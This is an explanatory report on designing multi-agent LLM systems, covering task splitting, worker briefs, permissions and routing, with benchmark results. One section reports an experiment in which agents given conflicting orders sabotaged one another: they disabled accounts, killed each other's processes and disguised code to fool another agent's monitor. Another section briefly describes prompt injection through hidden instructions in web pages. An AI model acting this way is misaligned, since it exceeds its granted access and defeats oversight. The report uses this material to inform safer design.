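Omissions were far more common than duplicates. A language model gave the splits GPT-4o made without help 0.76 out of 1 for solvability, 0.82 for completeness and 0.99 for non-redundancy. AOP raised solvability to 0.94 and completeness to 0.97.

### What the checks were worth

Most of the 292 questions in the main experiment require a search and then some arithmetic, such as finding how much more a BMW X5 costs than a Tesla Model 3. Every agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the scores are now out of date.

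| System | Correct answers | Tokens for the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 33.3% | 0.11 million |
| Plain planner | 30.0% | 0.78 million |
| Plain planner, with every agent trying every sub-task | 35.2% | 3.76 million |
| ReAct (alternates between reasoning and acting) | 37.6% | 2.66 million |
| HUSKY (chooses each step after seeing the last result) | 39.6% | 0.98 million |
| AOP without the detector | 36.6% | 1.34 million |
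| AOP without the score predictor | 38.7% | 1.54 million |
| AOP | 43.7% | 1.50 million |

The plain planner answered about ten fewer questions correctly than GPT-4o alone. Its agents could search the web and run code, while GPT-4o alone received only the question, so splitting the work seems to have hurt more than the tools helped. But on two other sets of questions, the plain planner scored 2.5 points higher than GPT-4o alone on one and half a point lower on the other.

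AOP leads HUSKY, the runner-up, by 4.1 points, or about 12 of the 292 questions. If the two scores came from separate samples of this size, the difference would be uncertain by about eight points either way, so the lead could be luck. However, AOP also beat the next-best system by five points on each of the other two sets. Its ten-point lead over GPT-4o alone is less likely to be luck, but part of it could come from the tools.

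Removing the detector lowered AOP's score by 7.1 points, more than removing any other part, though the detector used only about a tenth of AOP's tokens. Current models probably forget fewer details when they write a plan. Still, asking a second agent to compare the plan with the request takes so few tokens that it seems worth doing for any job where a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Splitting first or splitting along the way

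In hierarchical task network planning, which goes back to the 1970s, a program breaks up a job using a library of methods, each of which replaces one large task with several smaller ones. The program applies these methods until every remaining task is an action it can carry out directly. People had to write the library by hand for every field. A language model can propose a split for a job that nobody has written a method for, but nothing guarantees that the split will work.

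Early language-model systems split tasks at different points. HuggingGPT (2023) did it at the start. ChatGPT listed the sub-tasks, picked a specialised model for each from the Hugging Face website, and summarised the results. In ADaPT (2024), an agent first attempted the whole task, and the system split it only if the attempt failed. It also split any sub-task that failed.

Splitting the job first lets independent pieces start at the same time, and somebody can check the plan before any work begins. But the planner has to guess at things that the work would reveal. Splitting along the way avoids this, but it builds up a long history that may itself cause mistakes. In the AOP experiment, the two systems that worked step by step beat the plain planner by 8 to 10 points, but a plan made at the start and then checked beat both, so the quality of the split mattered at least as much as its timing.

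Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the timing more directly in *When to Use Subagents*. Their system, SAIGE, starts a worker only when the work so far reveals a suitable place to divide it. They compared it with a version that, before starting, fixed the whole dependency graph, a diagram of which sub-tasks need the results of others. With up to four agents, the two scored almost the same on research reports, at 55.2 for splitting along the way and 55.0 for splitting first. On a varied set of everyday tasks, splitting along the way scored higher, at 71.8 against 68.9.

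When Yuan and colleagues allowed six agents, scores fell by about eight points with both fixed plans (68.9 to 61.0) and flexible ones (71.8 to 64.0). They conclude from the first drop that fixed plans cope badly with varied tasks as the number of agents grows, but the flexible version's lead stayed at about three points. With only two agents, the fixed plan was slightly better.

A planning agent can also split up the whole job at the start and change the plan later. *QED* (2026) describes a system for writing mathematical proofs that first plans a full graph of intermediate claims, and can revise or replace the graph if the proof fails.

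Some systems decide whether to split a task before they plan anything. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives each request a complexity score from 0 to 10 and splits only those that reach 7. Across 13 benchmarks, removing the splitting step lowered average accuracy by 3.3 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 5.5 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. Removing the score lowered it more, by 3.6 and 7.9 points respectively, which suggests that deciding when to split mattered at least as much as being able to split.

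Their formula for the score is crude, though. It adds up the length of the request, the number of separate requirements, and words that suggest particular subjects, tools or kinds of reasoning. A request of fewer than twenty words with a single requirement can't score above 6.6, so "Replace the shop's payment library" would always go to one agent, however large the shop's codebase is. A planner needs to look at the job itself, which for software means reading the code.

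### Where to cut

Yuan and colleagues also propose a rule for where to divide a job. They draw a finished job as a graph of steps, with an arrow from each step to any later step that needs its result. Some arrows are "bridges", meaning that removing one would split the graph into two unconnected parts. Only one result crosses a bridge, so the worker on the far side needs only that result, not the rest of the history.

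The saving can be large because an agent rereads its whole history at every step. In a job with 100 steps of equal length, a single agent rereads 4,950 earlier steps in total. If a bridge divides the job in half, each of two agents rereads 1,225 steps, and the second also rereads the one result it received at most 50 times. The total is about 2,500, or roughly half. This calculation assumes that the single agent never summarises or clears its history, but many harnesses now do this automatically.

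The table shows the scores with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The middle column gives the range for three other team systems, which don't use the bridge rule.

| Benchmark | One agent | Other team systems | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line jobs) | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo (writing a whole code project) | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
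| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |

On the two coding benchmarks, the other teams all did worse than a single agent, and SAIGE roughly matched it. Yuan and colleagues examined the records afterwards and found fewer bridges in the coding jobs, where each step tends to depend on many earlier ones. On research and everyday tasks, where they found more bridges, SAIGE did best. The pattern was the same with a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

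They also found that inventing a false boundary between sub-tasks was worse than missing a real one. A missed boundary makes an agent read more than it needs, but a false one can leave an agent waiting for information that never arrives. A planner that is unsure whether two pieces are separate should probably keep them together.

### How large to make each piece

The right level of detail depends on the job. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey that covers robots as well as software agents, notes that goals that are too coarse overwhelm whatever carries them out, while goals that are too fine add coordination overhead. The planner prompt in *Skill-MAS* (2026) specifies three to six sub-tasks in most cases. The everyday tasks that Yuan and colleagues studied had 2.8 bridges on average, which would divide each task into about four pieces, and SAIGE performed best on them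 with a limit of four agents. Allowing workers to split their own sub-tasks made the results worse.

Anchan and Sen turn the tradeoff between long contexts and lossy handovers into a formula for one kind of job, a long chain of similar steps. In their model, the best number of steps per agent is approximately

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda k}}$$

where $h$ is the cost of a handover, $\lambda$ is how quickly mistakes become more likely as the context grows, and $k$ is the number of tokens that each step adds. In their ledger example, $h$ is 0.02, $\lambda$ is 0.000005 and $k$ is 400, so each agent should check four or five transactions. Because of the square root, the answer isn't very sensitive to these guesses. If handovers were four times as costly, the pieces should only be twice as long.

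They tested the model on a real ledger task with agents that each handled five steps. They used separate measurements of $h$ and of how accuracy declined to predict that dividing the work would help on tasks of ten or more steps. It helped at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within nine points of the prediction, but they didn't test tasks shorter than 20 steps, so the ten-step threshold is unconfirmed. The benefit in this model comes entirely from shorter contexts, so a single agent that wrote itself a summary and cleared its context every few steps would do equally well.

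### A controlled test with tax decisions

Most comparisons of large and small pieces also change the prompts, the tools or the total amount of work. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, changed only how many workers shared the same five decisions about value-added tax on a sale. The workers had to decide:

1. what kind of goods or service the sale involves
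2. which country's rules apply
3. what the tax rate is
4. whether the sale is exempt
5. whether the customer must account for the tax instead of the supplier, which tax law calls a reverse charge

The country depends on the kind of goods, the rate and exemption depend on both, and the reverse-charge decision depends on all the earlier decisions. Ordinary software assigned the decisions in this order and checked the format of each answer, so no model acted as planner and the experiment measured only the effect of the split. Each arrangement handled 40 made-up cases five times, and a program containing the tax rules supplied the right answers.

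| Arrangement | Correct | Tokens per case | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent without the coordinating software | 75.5% | 11,899 | 11.8 s |
| One worker for all five decisions | 72.0% | 11,317 | 12.1 s |
| Two workers (decisions 1–2 and 3–5) | 83.0% | 14,590 | 15.8 s |
| Three workers (1, 2 and 3–5) | 83.0% | 13,591 | 16.7 s |
| Five workers, one decision each | 77.0% | 15,845 | 18.4 s |

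The errors suggest why two or three workers did best. The single agent made 49 errors, 30 of which first appeared in the choice of country. With five workers, that mistake was rare, but 39 of 46 errors first appeared in the reverse-charge decision, where the last worker had to reconcile four records written by other workers. The arrangements with two and three workers, which made 34 errors each, kept the last three decisions together.

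This explanation is plausible, but the result it explains may not be real. None of Santos's four preplanned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Two workers beat one by 11 points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 21, and beat five by 6 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 12.5. A single agent with a longer prompt, using nearly as many tokens as the two workers, reached 76.5%, and the remaining gap between it and the two workers could also be due to chance. Santos estimates that a proper test would need about 90 cases.

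Repeating a whole job may help more than splitting it. When Santos made the single worker handling all five decisions time out and start again, its accuracy rose to 88.0%, the highest in the study, but it used about 2.9 times as many tokens. The restarts gave the worker several complete attempts, and the software rejected those that failed its checks.

Santos also replaced one correct record with a false one in the right format. Accuracy fell by 31.5 points with one worker, and by 46 to 48.5 points with two, three or five. Later workers treated the false record as fact, so a handoff between workers is also a point where a mistake can be accepted as a finished result.

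The study's original set-up accidentally left the split incomplete. It omitted the invoice amounts from what the reverse-charge worker was meant to receive, so every case that needed an amount failed under the two-worker split. Santos corrected this and reran the whole comparison.

### One step per agent

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) went to the opposite extreme and gave each agent a single step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. The player can use a third peg but may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

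In the MAKER system, each agent received the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The agent returned one move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next agent. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, which was small and cheap even at the time.

A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves has practically no chance of making a million correct ones. MAKER therefore asked several agents for each move and continued until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It also threw away any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because these were signs that the model had become confused. If an agent is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of $k$ votes picks the right move with probability

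$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

With $p = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of completing the whole puzzle without a mistake rises to 99.9%. The actual run had no mistakes.

The voting depends on the sub-tasks being tiny. If an agent made a mistake on 1% of moves and had to produce 500 at a time, fewer than one attempt in a hundred would be entirely correct. By the paper's formula, the expected cost would be more than a hundred times higher than with one move per agent.

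The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The strategy is already known, so nobody has to work out how to divide the job. An agent can work from the disks' current position without knowing the earlier moves. Each step has one right answer, short enough for software to compare exactly. Mistakes were also close to random. When the model answered the same 10,000 sampled steps twice, it got none wrong both times. Most real work has none of these properties. For example, two correct refund functions may not share a single line, so a simple vote couldn't choose between them.

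In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that the method fails on another puzzle because mistakes there aren't random. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of $n$ pieces swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. With one-move agents and voting, o4-mini couldn't reliably get past $n = 11$, or 143 moves. Most positions were easy for it, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed the wrong answer. When the agents disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had them work out the next eight moves, which often exposed the mistake. This got o4-mini to $n = 13$, or 195 moves. An agent on a hard step sometimes needs to see where the step leads, which it can't do if the work is split into single steps.

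Both studies also banned tools. As Pushkin and Abbé note, models like these can write a short program that prints the entire solution, and an agent with a command line would do that.

### Splitting the payment-library job

The invented job of replacing a web shop's payment library shows how a planner might apply all this. The planner would start by reading the code to find out what uses the old library. Suppose it finds four modules: checkout, refunds, subscriptions and accounting. It could then divide the job into six sub-tasks:

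| Sub-task | Time | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Write a shared interface, the set of functions through which the whole shop will use the new library | 2 hours | Nothing |
| Convert checkout | 3 hours | The interface |
| Convert refunds | 3 hours | The interface |
| Convert subscriptions | 3 hours | The interface |
| Convert accounting | 3 hours | The interface |
| Test everything together and repair any faults | 2 hours | All four modules |

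In the dependency graph, an arrow runs from the interface to each of the four modules, and another runs from each module to joint testing. No arrows connect the modules to each other, so four workers can convert them at the same time once the interface is ready.

A sub-task is solvable if one worker can finish it with the tools it has. The worker converting refunds, for example, needs a test account with the payment company to try out a refund. To check completeness, the planner compares the list of sub-tasks with the request. If the shop wants customers' saved cards to keep working, the subscriptions sub-task has to include that, and the refunds sub-task has to cover purchases made before the switch. To avoid redundancy, the planner puts anything that all four modules need, such as handling a declined card, only in the interface.

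Under the strict rule of Yuan and colleagues, this job shouldn't be split, because none of its eight arrows is a bridge. Removing the arrow from the interface to checkout, for instance, leaves checkout connected to everything else through the joint testing. The rule excludes any job that fans out from one result and comes back together, the pattern that makes parallel work useful. It seems too strict here, since the interface is short and four workers can easily read the same copy. But the poor results of teams on coding benchmarks still give the planner reason to look for hidden connections. If refunds and accounting both change the same database table, the plan has missed an arrow between them, and one worker should probably convert both.

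A bad split would skip the interface and start all four conversions immediately to save two hours. The fault is already visible in the plan, because each of the four sub-tasks includes writing code to connect to the new library. If nobody notices it there, it will show again within minutes, when the four workers each write their own version of that code. If nobody notices it then either, it will appear in joint testing. Every module passes its own tests, but checkout records a €20 payment as 2,000 cents, and refunds reads the number as euros and tries to send the customer €2,000. The last worker then has to choose one version and rewrite the other modules to match, which will take much longer than the two hours saved.

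## Writing the brief: what each worker is told and allowed to do

A planner may spend an hour reading code and settling questions before it hands out any work. A new worker has none of this context unless its brief includes it, so a good split can still fail if the planner describes the tasks badly.

### What a brief contains

Each worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries, according to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). UT Austin's slides *Orchestration patterns* add a budget and a rule for when to stop. A worker also needs the files, facts and earlier decisions that its task depends on.

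| Part of the brief | What it settles | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The result the worker should produce, and its purpose | The worker guesses what the planner meant |
| Boundaries | Which work belongs to somebody else | Two workers do the same thing, or each leaves it to the other |
| Inputs | What the worker should read and treat as decided | The worker repeats earlier research or contradicts an earlier decision |
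| Output format | What to return, and in what form | The planner can't combine the results, or has to ask again |
| Tools and access | Where to look and what the worker may change | The worker searches in the wrong place or changes something it shouldn't |
| Effort limit | How much time or how many tool calls the piece deserves | An easy question uses up the budget for a hard one |
| Stopping condition | When to finish, and when to give up and report | The worker keeps looking for something that doesn't exist |

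In the slides' short example, a worker has to find out why a published schedule is out of date. It must return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one small proposed fix. It may search two folders but not the whole home directory, and it may not edit anything or redesign the software that builds the schedule. It stops when it has one cause that somebody can test, or after 12 minutes.

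Missing inputs are probably the easiest fault to overlook, because the planner has the information in its own context window and nothing there shows that the worker lacks it. In Santos's tax experiment, leaving the invoice amounts out of one worker's inputs made every case that needed them fail.

The wrong tools can make a task impossible. Anthropic gives the example of an agent searching the web for something that exists only in a company's Slack messages. Poor tool descriptions also mislead workers. Anthropic had one agent try out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite its description. Other agents then finished tasks with the tool in 40% less time.

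### How Anthropic's research system delegates

Anthropic's system answers research questions by searching the web and other sources, such as a company's documents. The planner first makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the window holds only 200,000 tokens. It then starts several workers at once, usually three to five. Each worker searches, judges the results, looks for gaps and searches again before returning its findings. The planner can then start more workers or finish the report, and a separate agent adds the citations.

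In the version Anthropic described in June 2025, the planner waited for each group of workers to finish and couldn't redirect them while they worked, so a worker that misunderstood its brief would continue in the wrong direction until it finished.

At first, the planner sometimes wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker studied the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The planner could probably have prevented the duplication by adding a few words about the period and the other workers' tasks.

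Early versions also started 50 workers for simple questions. Anthropic found that agents are bad at judging how much effort a question deserves, so it put rules in the planner's prompt. Under these rules, finding a simple fact takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison may take two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can take more than ten workers with clearly divided responsibilities. Anthropic chose these numbers for models that are now well out of date and hasn't published a test of them. Still, a planner without any such rule has no basis for treating a small question differently from a large one.

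Testers noticed that the system tended to choose websites written to rank highly in search results over more authoritative academic papers and personal blogs. Adding advice on source quality to the prompts helped correct this.

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as planner and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the search and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

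This comparison can't show how much of the gain came from delegating, because Anthropic did not equalise token use. In Anthropic's data, a typical agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team used about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in scores. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem.

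A planner barely helped with web research when Kim and colleagues tried to match the budgets. Extra tokens may therefore explain much of the gap, though having only one context window would have limited how much a single agent could read. The 90.2% is also hard to interpret because Anthropic gave no underlying scores. It could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%.

### A fresh start or a copy of the planner's history

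A planner can copy its whole history into the worker's context window instead of writing everything down. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) prints the complete October 2026 instructions of two popular programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both agents offer this choice. A Claude Code worker starts with only its brief unless the planner asks for a "fork", which inherits the full conversation. Codex has a similar setting and also starts workers fresh by default.

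Claude Code's instructions list several drawbacks of a fresh worker and advise against spawning one when in doubt. The brief and the worker's final summary both leave out details, and neither agent can tell what the other has missed. The worker reports its mistakes as confidently as its findings. It also tends to confirm any theory the planner gives it, so a planner that wants an independent review should hand over the code without its own conclusion.

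A copy of the planner starts with the planner's context, so it avoids most of the information loss that occurs when handing work to a new worker. But it also inherits the planner's dead ends and mistaken assumptions, so it is a poor choice for an independent review. In Claude Code, a copy must run on the planner's model, so the planner can't save money by using a cheaper model for an easy task.

The copy also has to reread the whole history at every step. AI companies charge much less for text they have recently processed and stored, but in the longest sessions Park and colleagues studied, rereading still made up as much as 73% of the bill.

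Their prices for Claude Opus 5.5 allow a rough comparison. Suppose a planner has built up 100,000 tokens of history and a worker needs 30 steps. Rereading the history at \$0.22 per million tokens costs about 66 cents. A fresh worker with a 2,000-token brief might have to read 20,000 tokens of files that the planner has already seen. Storing those 22,000 tokens at \$5.50 per million and then rereading them 30 times costs about 27 cents. With these numbers, the fresh worker is cheaper once the planner's history exceeds about 40,000 tokens, while a copy is cheaper early in a job. (This leaves out what each worker writes, and assumes that the company still has the planner's history in storage.)

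Park and colleagues also used recorded sessions to estimate how much separate contexts would save. A language model marked which earlier steps each step depended on, and the researchers recalculated the bill as if each sub-task's context had contained only those earlier steps. The estimated cost fell by 2% in the shortest sessions and 30% in the longest. These are upper estimates for a real team, because they leave out the cost of writing briefs and nobody tested whether the agents could still complete the tasks.

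There are options between the two. A planner can write a short brief and point to the files worth reading, as Claude Code's instructions recommend. *Building an internal agent* describes a working harness in which the planner picks the files each worker can see. Claude Code and Codex also let a planner send a new task to a worker it has used before, which makes sense when the new task depends heavily on the old one.

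A copy seems most useful for a short errand that depends on a long discussion. For a larger task, writing a brief also lets the planner check its own understanding. According to Claude Code's instructions, a planner that can't write a clear brief doesn't understand the task well enough to hand it off.

### Decisions that nobody wrote down

Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, raised a more basic objection in June 2025. Its essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents* rests on two principles, which *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes. The first is that agents should share context, including full records of what they have done, not just individual messages. The second is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

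Cognition gives the example of two workers building a copy of Flappy Bird, a simple game in which a bird flies between pipes. One builds the background and the other builds the bird. My Weird Prompts' *Making Multi-Agent AI Actually Work* retells a version in which the first worker makes a background in the style of Super Mario and the second makes a bird that doesn't match it. Each piece may be fine by itself, but the planner has to reconcile them because neither worker knew that its choices affected the other's work. *Lessons from Walden Yan*, a collection of remarks by Cognition's co-founder, explains that in real software these hidden choices concern things such as code style and how to treat unusual inputs.

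More detailed instructions don't fully solve this. *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system* quotes Cognition's report that when a large model described a code change and a small model carried it out, the small model often made the wrong edit because of very slight ambiguities in the description. More recent systems usually had one model both choose the edit and make it.

Copying the planner's history to each worker doesn't fully solve it either. Two workers share the same history up to the split, but each then makes decisions the other can't see. Following Cognition's first principle therefore isn't enough to satisfy its second when workers run in parallel.

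Several readers thought Anthropic and Cognition mostly agreed, although Anthropic's account of its research system, published the same month, seemed to contradict Cognition. *The Case Against Multi-Agents* (2025) pointed out that Cognition itself proposed a second model to compress an agent's history, which already makes two agents. Plushcap's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* summarises the reply from the software company LangChain, which said that reading is easier to divide than writing. Workers writing parts of one program can interfere with each other, unlike workers reading the same web page. Anthropic had also said that most programming offered fewer truly parallel tasks than research.

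Cognition has since moved in this direction. According to eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), Cognition accepts extra agents for research or review in its 2026 follow-up, as long as only one agent writes.

The one-writer rule is safe, but it seems stricter than necessary. Carlini's 16 agents wrote a working compiler together, and the Fermat team had a thousand agents writing parts of one proof. Proofs are a favourable case because an agent needs only the statement of a result to use it, and can ignore how it was proved. A planner can aim for something similar by settling the decisions that several pieces share before work starts on any of them.

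Codex's instructions set a weaker rule that lets several workers write as long as no two change the same files. This prevents them from overwriting each other's work, but not from making incompatible choices. The mix-up between cents and euros in the invented payment job could happen even if the workers changed different files.

### Giving a worker only the access it needs

A brief also gives the worker authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes delegation from splitting a job because delegation also assigns authority and responsibility. The paper proposes a framework for delegating safely but doesn't test it in experiments.

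One of their rules is that an agent must never pass on its full set of permissions. It should give a worker only the permissions its sub-task requires, and a worker that delegates further should narrow them again. The limits can be finer than access to a whole tool or database. For example, a worker might be allowed to read certain rows of a customer table but not change them. Permission to do something should also be separate from permission to delegate it, since an agent that can do a job well may still be a poor judge of who else should do it.

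Narrow access limits the damage from mistakes and from what security researchers call the confused deputy problem. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and a worker with valid access reads and follows them. The attacker doesn't need a password because the worker already has one. If that worker can only read product descriptions, the attacker gains very little.

Tomašev and colleagues would allow standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, a worker would get access only when needed and only for the duration of the task, sometimes after a person has approved it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes such a permission, which lets an agent trade up to \$50,000 between two set times. It expires automatically, and the owner can withdraw it sooner.

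A worker may overlook or misread a limit that is written only in its brief, or follow somebody else's instructions instead, so the harness has to enforce any important limit. The harnesses that Park and colleagues recorded give planners few ways to set such limits. In Claude Code, the planner picks a type of worker, and the definition of that type fixes its tools. The "Explore" type can't edit files, but the general-purpose type has every tool. In Codex, the command that starts a worker has settings for the model and the amount of reasoning, but none for narrowing the worker's access. A developer who wants tight limits for a particular piece of work therefore has to set them up before the planner starts.

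### Who answers for the work

Suppose a person asks agent A for something, A gives part of it to B, and B gives part of that to C. Under the scheme Tomašev and colleagues propose, B answers to A for everything A asked it to do, including C's part. B has to check C's work, and A has to check both B's own work and whether B checked C's.

Long chains of delegation make it hard to tell who caused a failure, and nobody can expect the person at the start to inspect every worker. The paper therefore proposes "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. It also calls for a permanent record of who delegated what to whom.

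This is more useful for deciding who should check what than for deciding who pays. The paper describes a market in which agents sign contracts and post money as security. In most current teams, the planner and its workers run under one company's account and have no money of their own to lose. The company that runs the planner will usually have to answer for the result. Tomašev and colleagues warn against naming a person as responsible who has no real control over the outcome, because that only provides someone to blame.

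A worker's responsibility is also limited because it sees only its own piece. A criminal could divide a harmful project into parts that each look innocent, and the harm might be visible only when somebody joins the results. In a well-meant job, mistakes can go unnoticed for the same reason. The refunds worker can confirm that its code sends back the amount it reads, but not that checkout stored that amount in the same unit. Only an agent that sees both pieces can check this, and in a planner-led team that is usually the planner.

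Explaining the purpose of a sub-task helps a worker notice when an instruction doesn't make sense. But it may mean sharing private information, which conflicts with keeping the worker's access narrow. A worker that notices a problem may still say nothing, since models tend to follow instructions and agree with whoever gives them. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge doubtful requests or ask a person to confirm them. A planner can encourage this by listing reasons to stop in the brief.

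### Orders that can't all be carried out

Workers may also follow clear briefs that contradict each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) includes an experiment based on behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same Python server program in a different language. All three could reach the machine it ran on, but none knew about the others. The researchers ran the four-hour test 120 times with each model.

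All the models soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them, and they began to sabotage each other. They disabled the other agents' accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly found and shut down the others' processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust version report itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone.

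Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out or when all but one gave up. In others, the agents realised their orders conflicted, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide. Mythos 5 reached a truce most often, in 98% of runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

The 98% is less reassuring than it seems, because some of those truces came only after one agent had won by force and then reversed what it had done. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the dispute with a speed contest between the languages, and the Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losers then abandoned their own orders. Even after a truce, at least two of the three orders remained unfulfilled, because a program can be written entirely in only one language.

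This experiment shows what can happen when workers get incompatible orders, and that better workers can't repair the mistake. It doesn't show how often planners issue such orders, because no planner took part. In a planner-led team, only the planner sees all the briefs, so before sending them it should look for any file, database or server that appears in more than one, and check that the requested end results can all be true at once. Each brief should also mention the other workers. The agents in the experiment took one another for saboteurs partly because nobody had told them that they had colleagues.

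Narrower permissions would also have helped. The agents could lock each other out because they had administrator access to the shared machine, far more access than translating a program requires. If each had worked on its own copy, a person could have chosen from three finished versions.

### A brief for the refunds module

In the invented payment job, the planner has finished the shared interface and is ready to hand out the four modules. Its brief for the refunds worker, which starts with a fresh context, might read as follows:

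> *Objective:* Convert the refunds module to the new payment library, using only the shared interface. The shop will switch libraries when all four modules are ready. Full and partial refunds must work for purchases made before and after the switch.  
> *Inputs:* Read the interface file and its notes first, then the refunds folder and its tests. All amounts are in whole cents, so €20 is 2,000. The interface already handles declined cards and finds payments made with the old library. We have ruled out copying old payments into the new system.  
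> *Boundaries:* Change only the refunds folder and its tests. Other workers are converting checkout, subscriptions and accounting at the same time. Accounting reads the refunds table, so don't change its columns.  
> *Tools and access:* You have your own copy of the code, a test account with the payment company, and read-only access to sample orders without customers' names. You can't reach live payments or publish code. Your access ends after four hours.  
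> *Effort limit:* This should take about three hours. Don't start other agents.  
> *Output:* Save your changes on a separate branch. In no more than 300 words, list the changed files, the test results including any failures, and every assumption that another module might also need to make.  
> *Stopping condition:* Stop when the old and new tests pass. Stop early and report if the interface lacks something you need, if you find changes in the refunds folder that aren't yours, if an instruction here seems wrong, or if you reach four hours.

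The line about cents adds a few tokens to the brief and prevents the €2,000 refund. The planner should put the same line in all four briefs, because it doesn't help if only one worker reads it. The request for assumptions covers decisions the planner didn't foresee. If the refunds worker reports that it rounds half a cent up and the accounting worker reports rounding it down, the planner can choose one rule before joint testing.

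The harness has to enforce the limits on live payments, publishing and the refunds table, because a worker could break any of them by mistake. A test account is especially important because the shop may not be able to recover money refunded to a real customer. The 300-word limit can remain a request, because if the worker exceeds it, the planner only has a little more to read.

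## Assigning the work, and deciding how many workers to use

Once the refunds brief is written, the planner has to choose a worker to carry it out. The choice matters when workers differ in their model, tools, instructions or price. If every worker is a copy of one model with the same tools, the planner only has to decide how many to start.

### Descriptions, track records and confidence

The method that takes the least effort is to compare the sub-task with a short description of each worker. This works well for hard limits, since a worker without a code interpreter can't run code. It works less well for judging quality, because the description may be false. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated a choice among ten workers, three of which greatly overstated their quality. Always picking the worker that claimed the highest quality gave an average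 quality of 0.55 out of 1, compared with 0.68 for picking at random and 0.95 for picking by true quality.

The setup almost guaranteed that result, because the three exaggerators claimed more than anyone else and so received all the work. When Prakash varied the number of exaggerators, the size of their exaggeration and the size of the team, trusting the claims did worse than chance in only 10 of 36 settings. Workers in one company's team have no business reason to lie, but an overconfident worker could do the same damage without lying.

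A track record is harder to inflate. The planner picks the worker that has succeeded most often on similar sub-tasks. But somebody has to judge every result, a new worker has no record, and an old record may mislead after a developer updates the model. (AOP partly avoids the problem of missing records by predicting scores from descriptions.)

The planner can also ask each worker how likely it is to succeed. Unlike a record, the answer takes the particular sub-task into account, but language models tend to be overconfident. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) measured the average gap between models' reported confidence and the share of answers they got right. The gap was 22 percentage points for a version of Grok 4.1 and 36 for Qwen3-14B. Adjusting the reported confidence using the models' results on other questions with known answers cut Grok's gap to 2 points.

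### Combining confidence with a track record

Wang and Shu (2026), in *MetaCogAgent*, use both kinds of evidence. Their system first gives each task to the next agent in turn, whatever the task is about. Before starting, the agent rates its chance of success. The system then combines this rating, $c^v$, with the agent's past success rate on that kind of task, $c^p$:

$$c = 0.6\,c^v + 0.4\,c^p$$

If $c$ is at least 0.5, the agent does the task. Otherwise the other agents rate themselves too, and the one with the highest score takes over. If nobody reaches 0.5, they all attempt the task and vote, with more weight given to more confident agents. If an agent's rating and record differ by more than 0.3, the system raises that agent's threshold by a fifth of the difference. After each task, the success rate of the agent that did it moves a tenth of the way towards 1 if it succeeded, or towards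 0 if it failed.

In one example, a coding agent received a task that combined programming with probability theory. It rated its chances at 0.45, but its success rate in mathematics was 0.27, so its combined score was 0.38. A reasoning agent scored 0.72, and an agent that specialised in looking things up scored 0.21. The reasoning agent took over and solved the task.

Wang and Shu tested the system on 700 tasks in reasoning, factual knowledge, programming, mathematics and common sense:

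| Method | Correct | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take turns | 61.8% | 700 |
| One agent does everything | 65.3% | 700 |
| Keywords in the task decide | 70.2% | 700 |
| AutoGen (agents work through conversation) | 73.7% | 1,456 |
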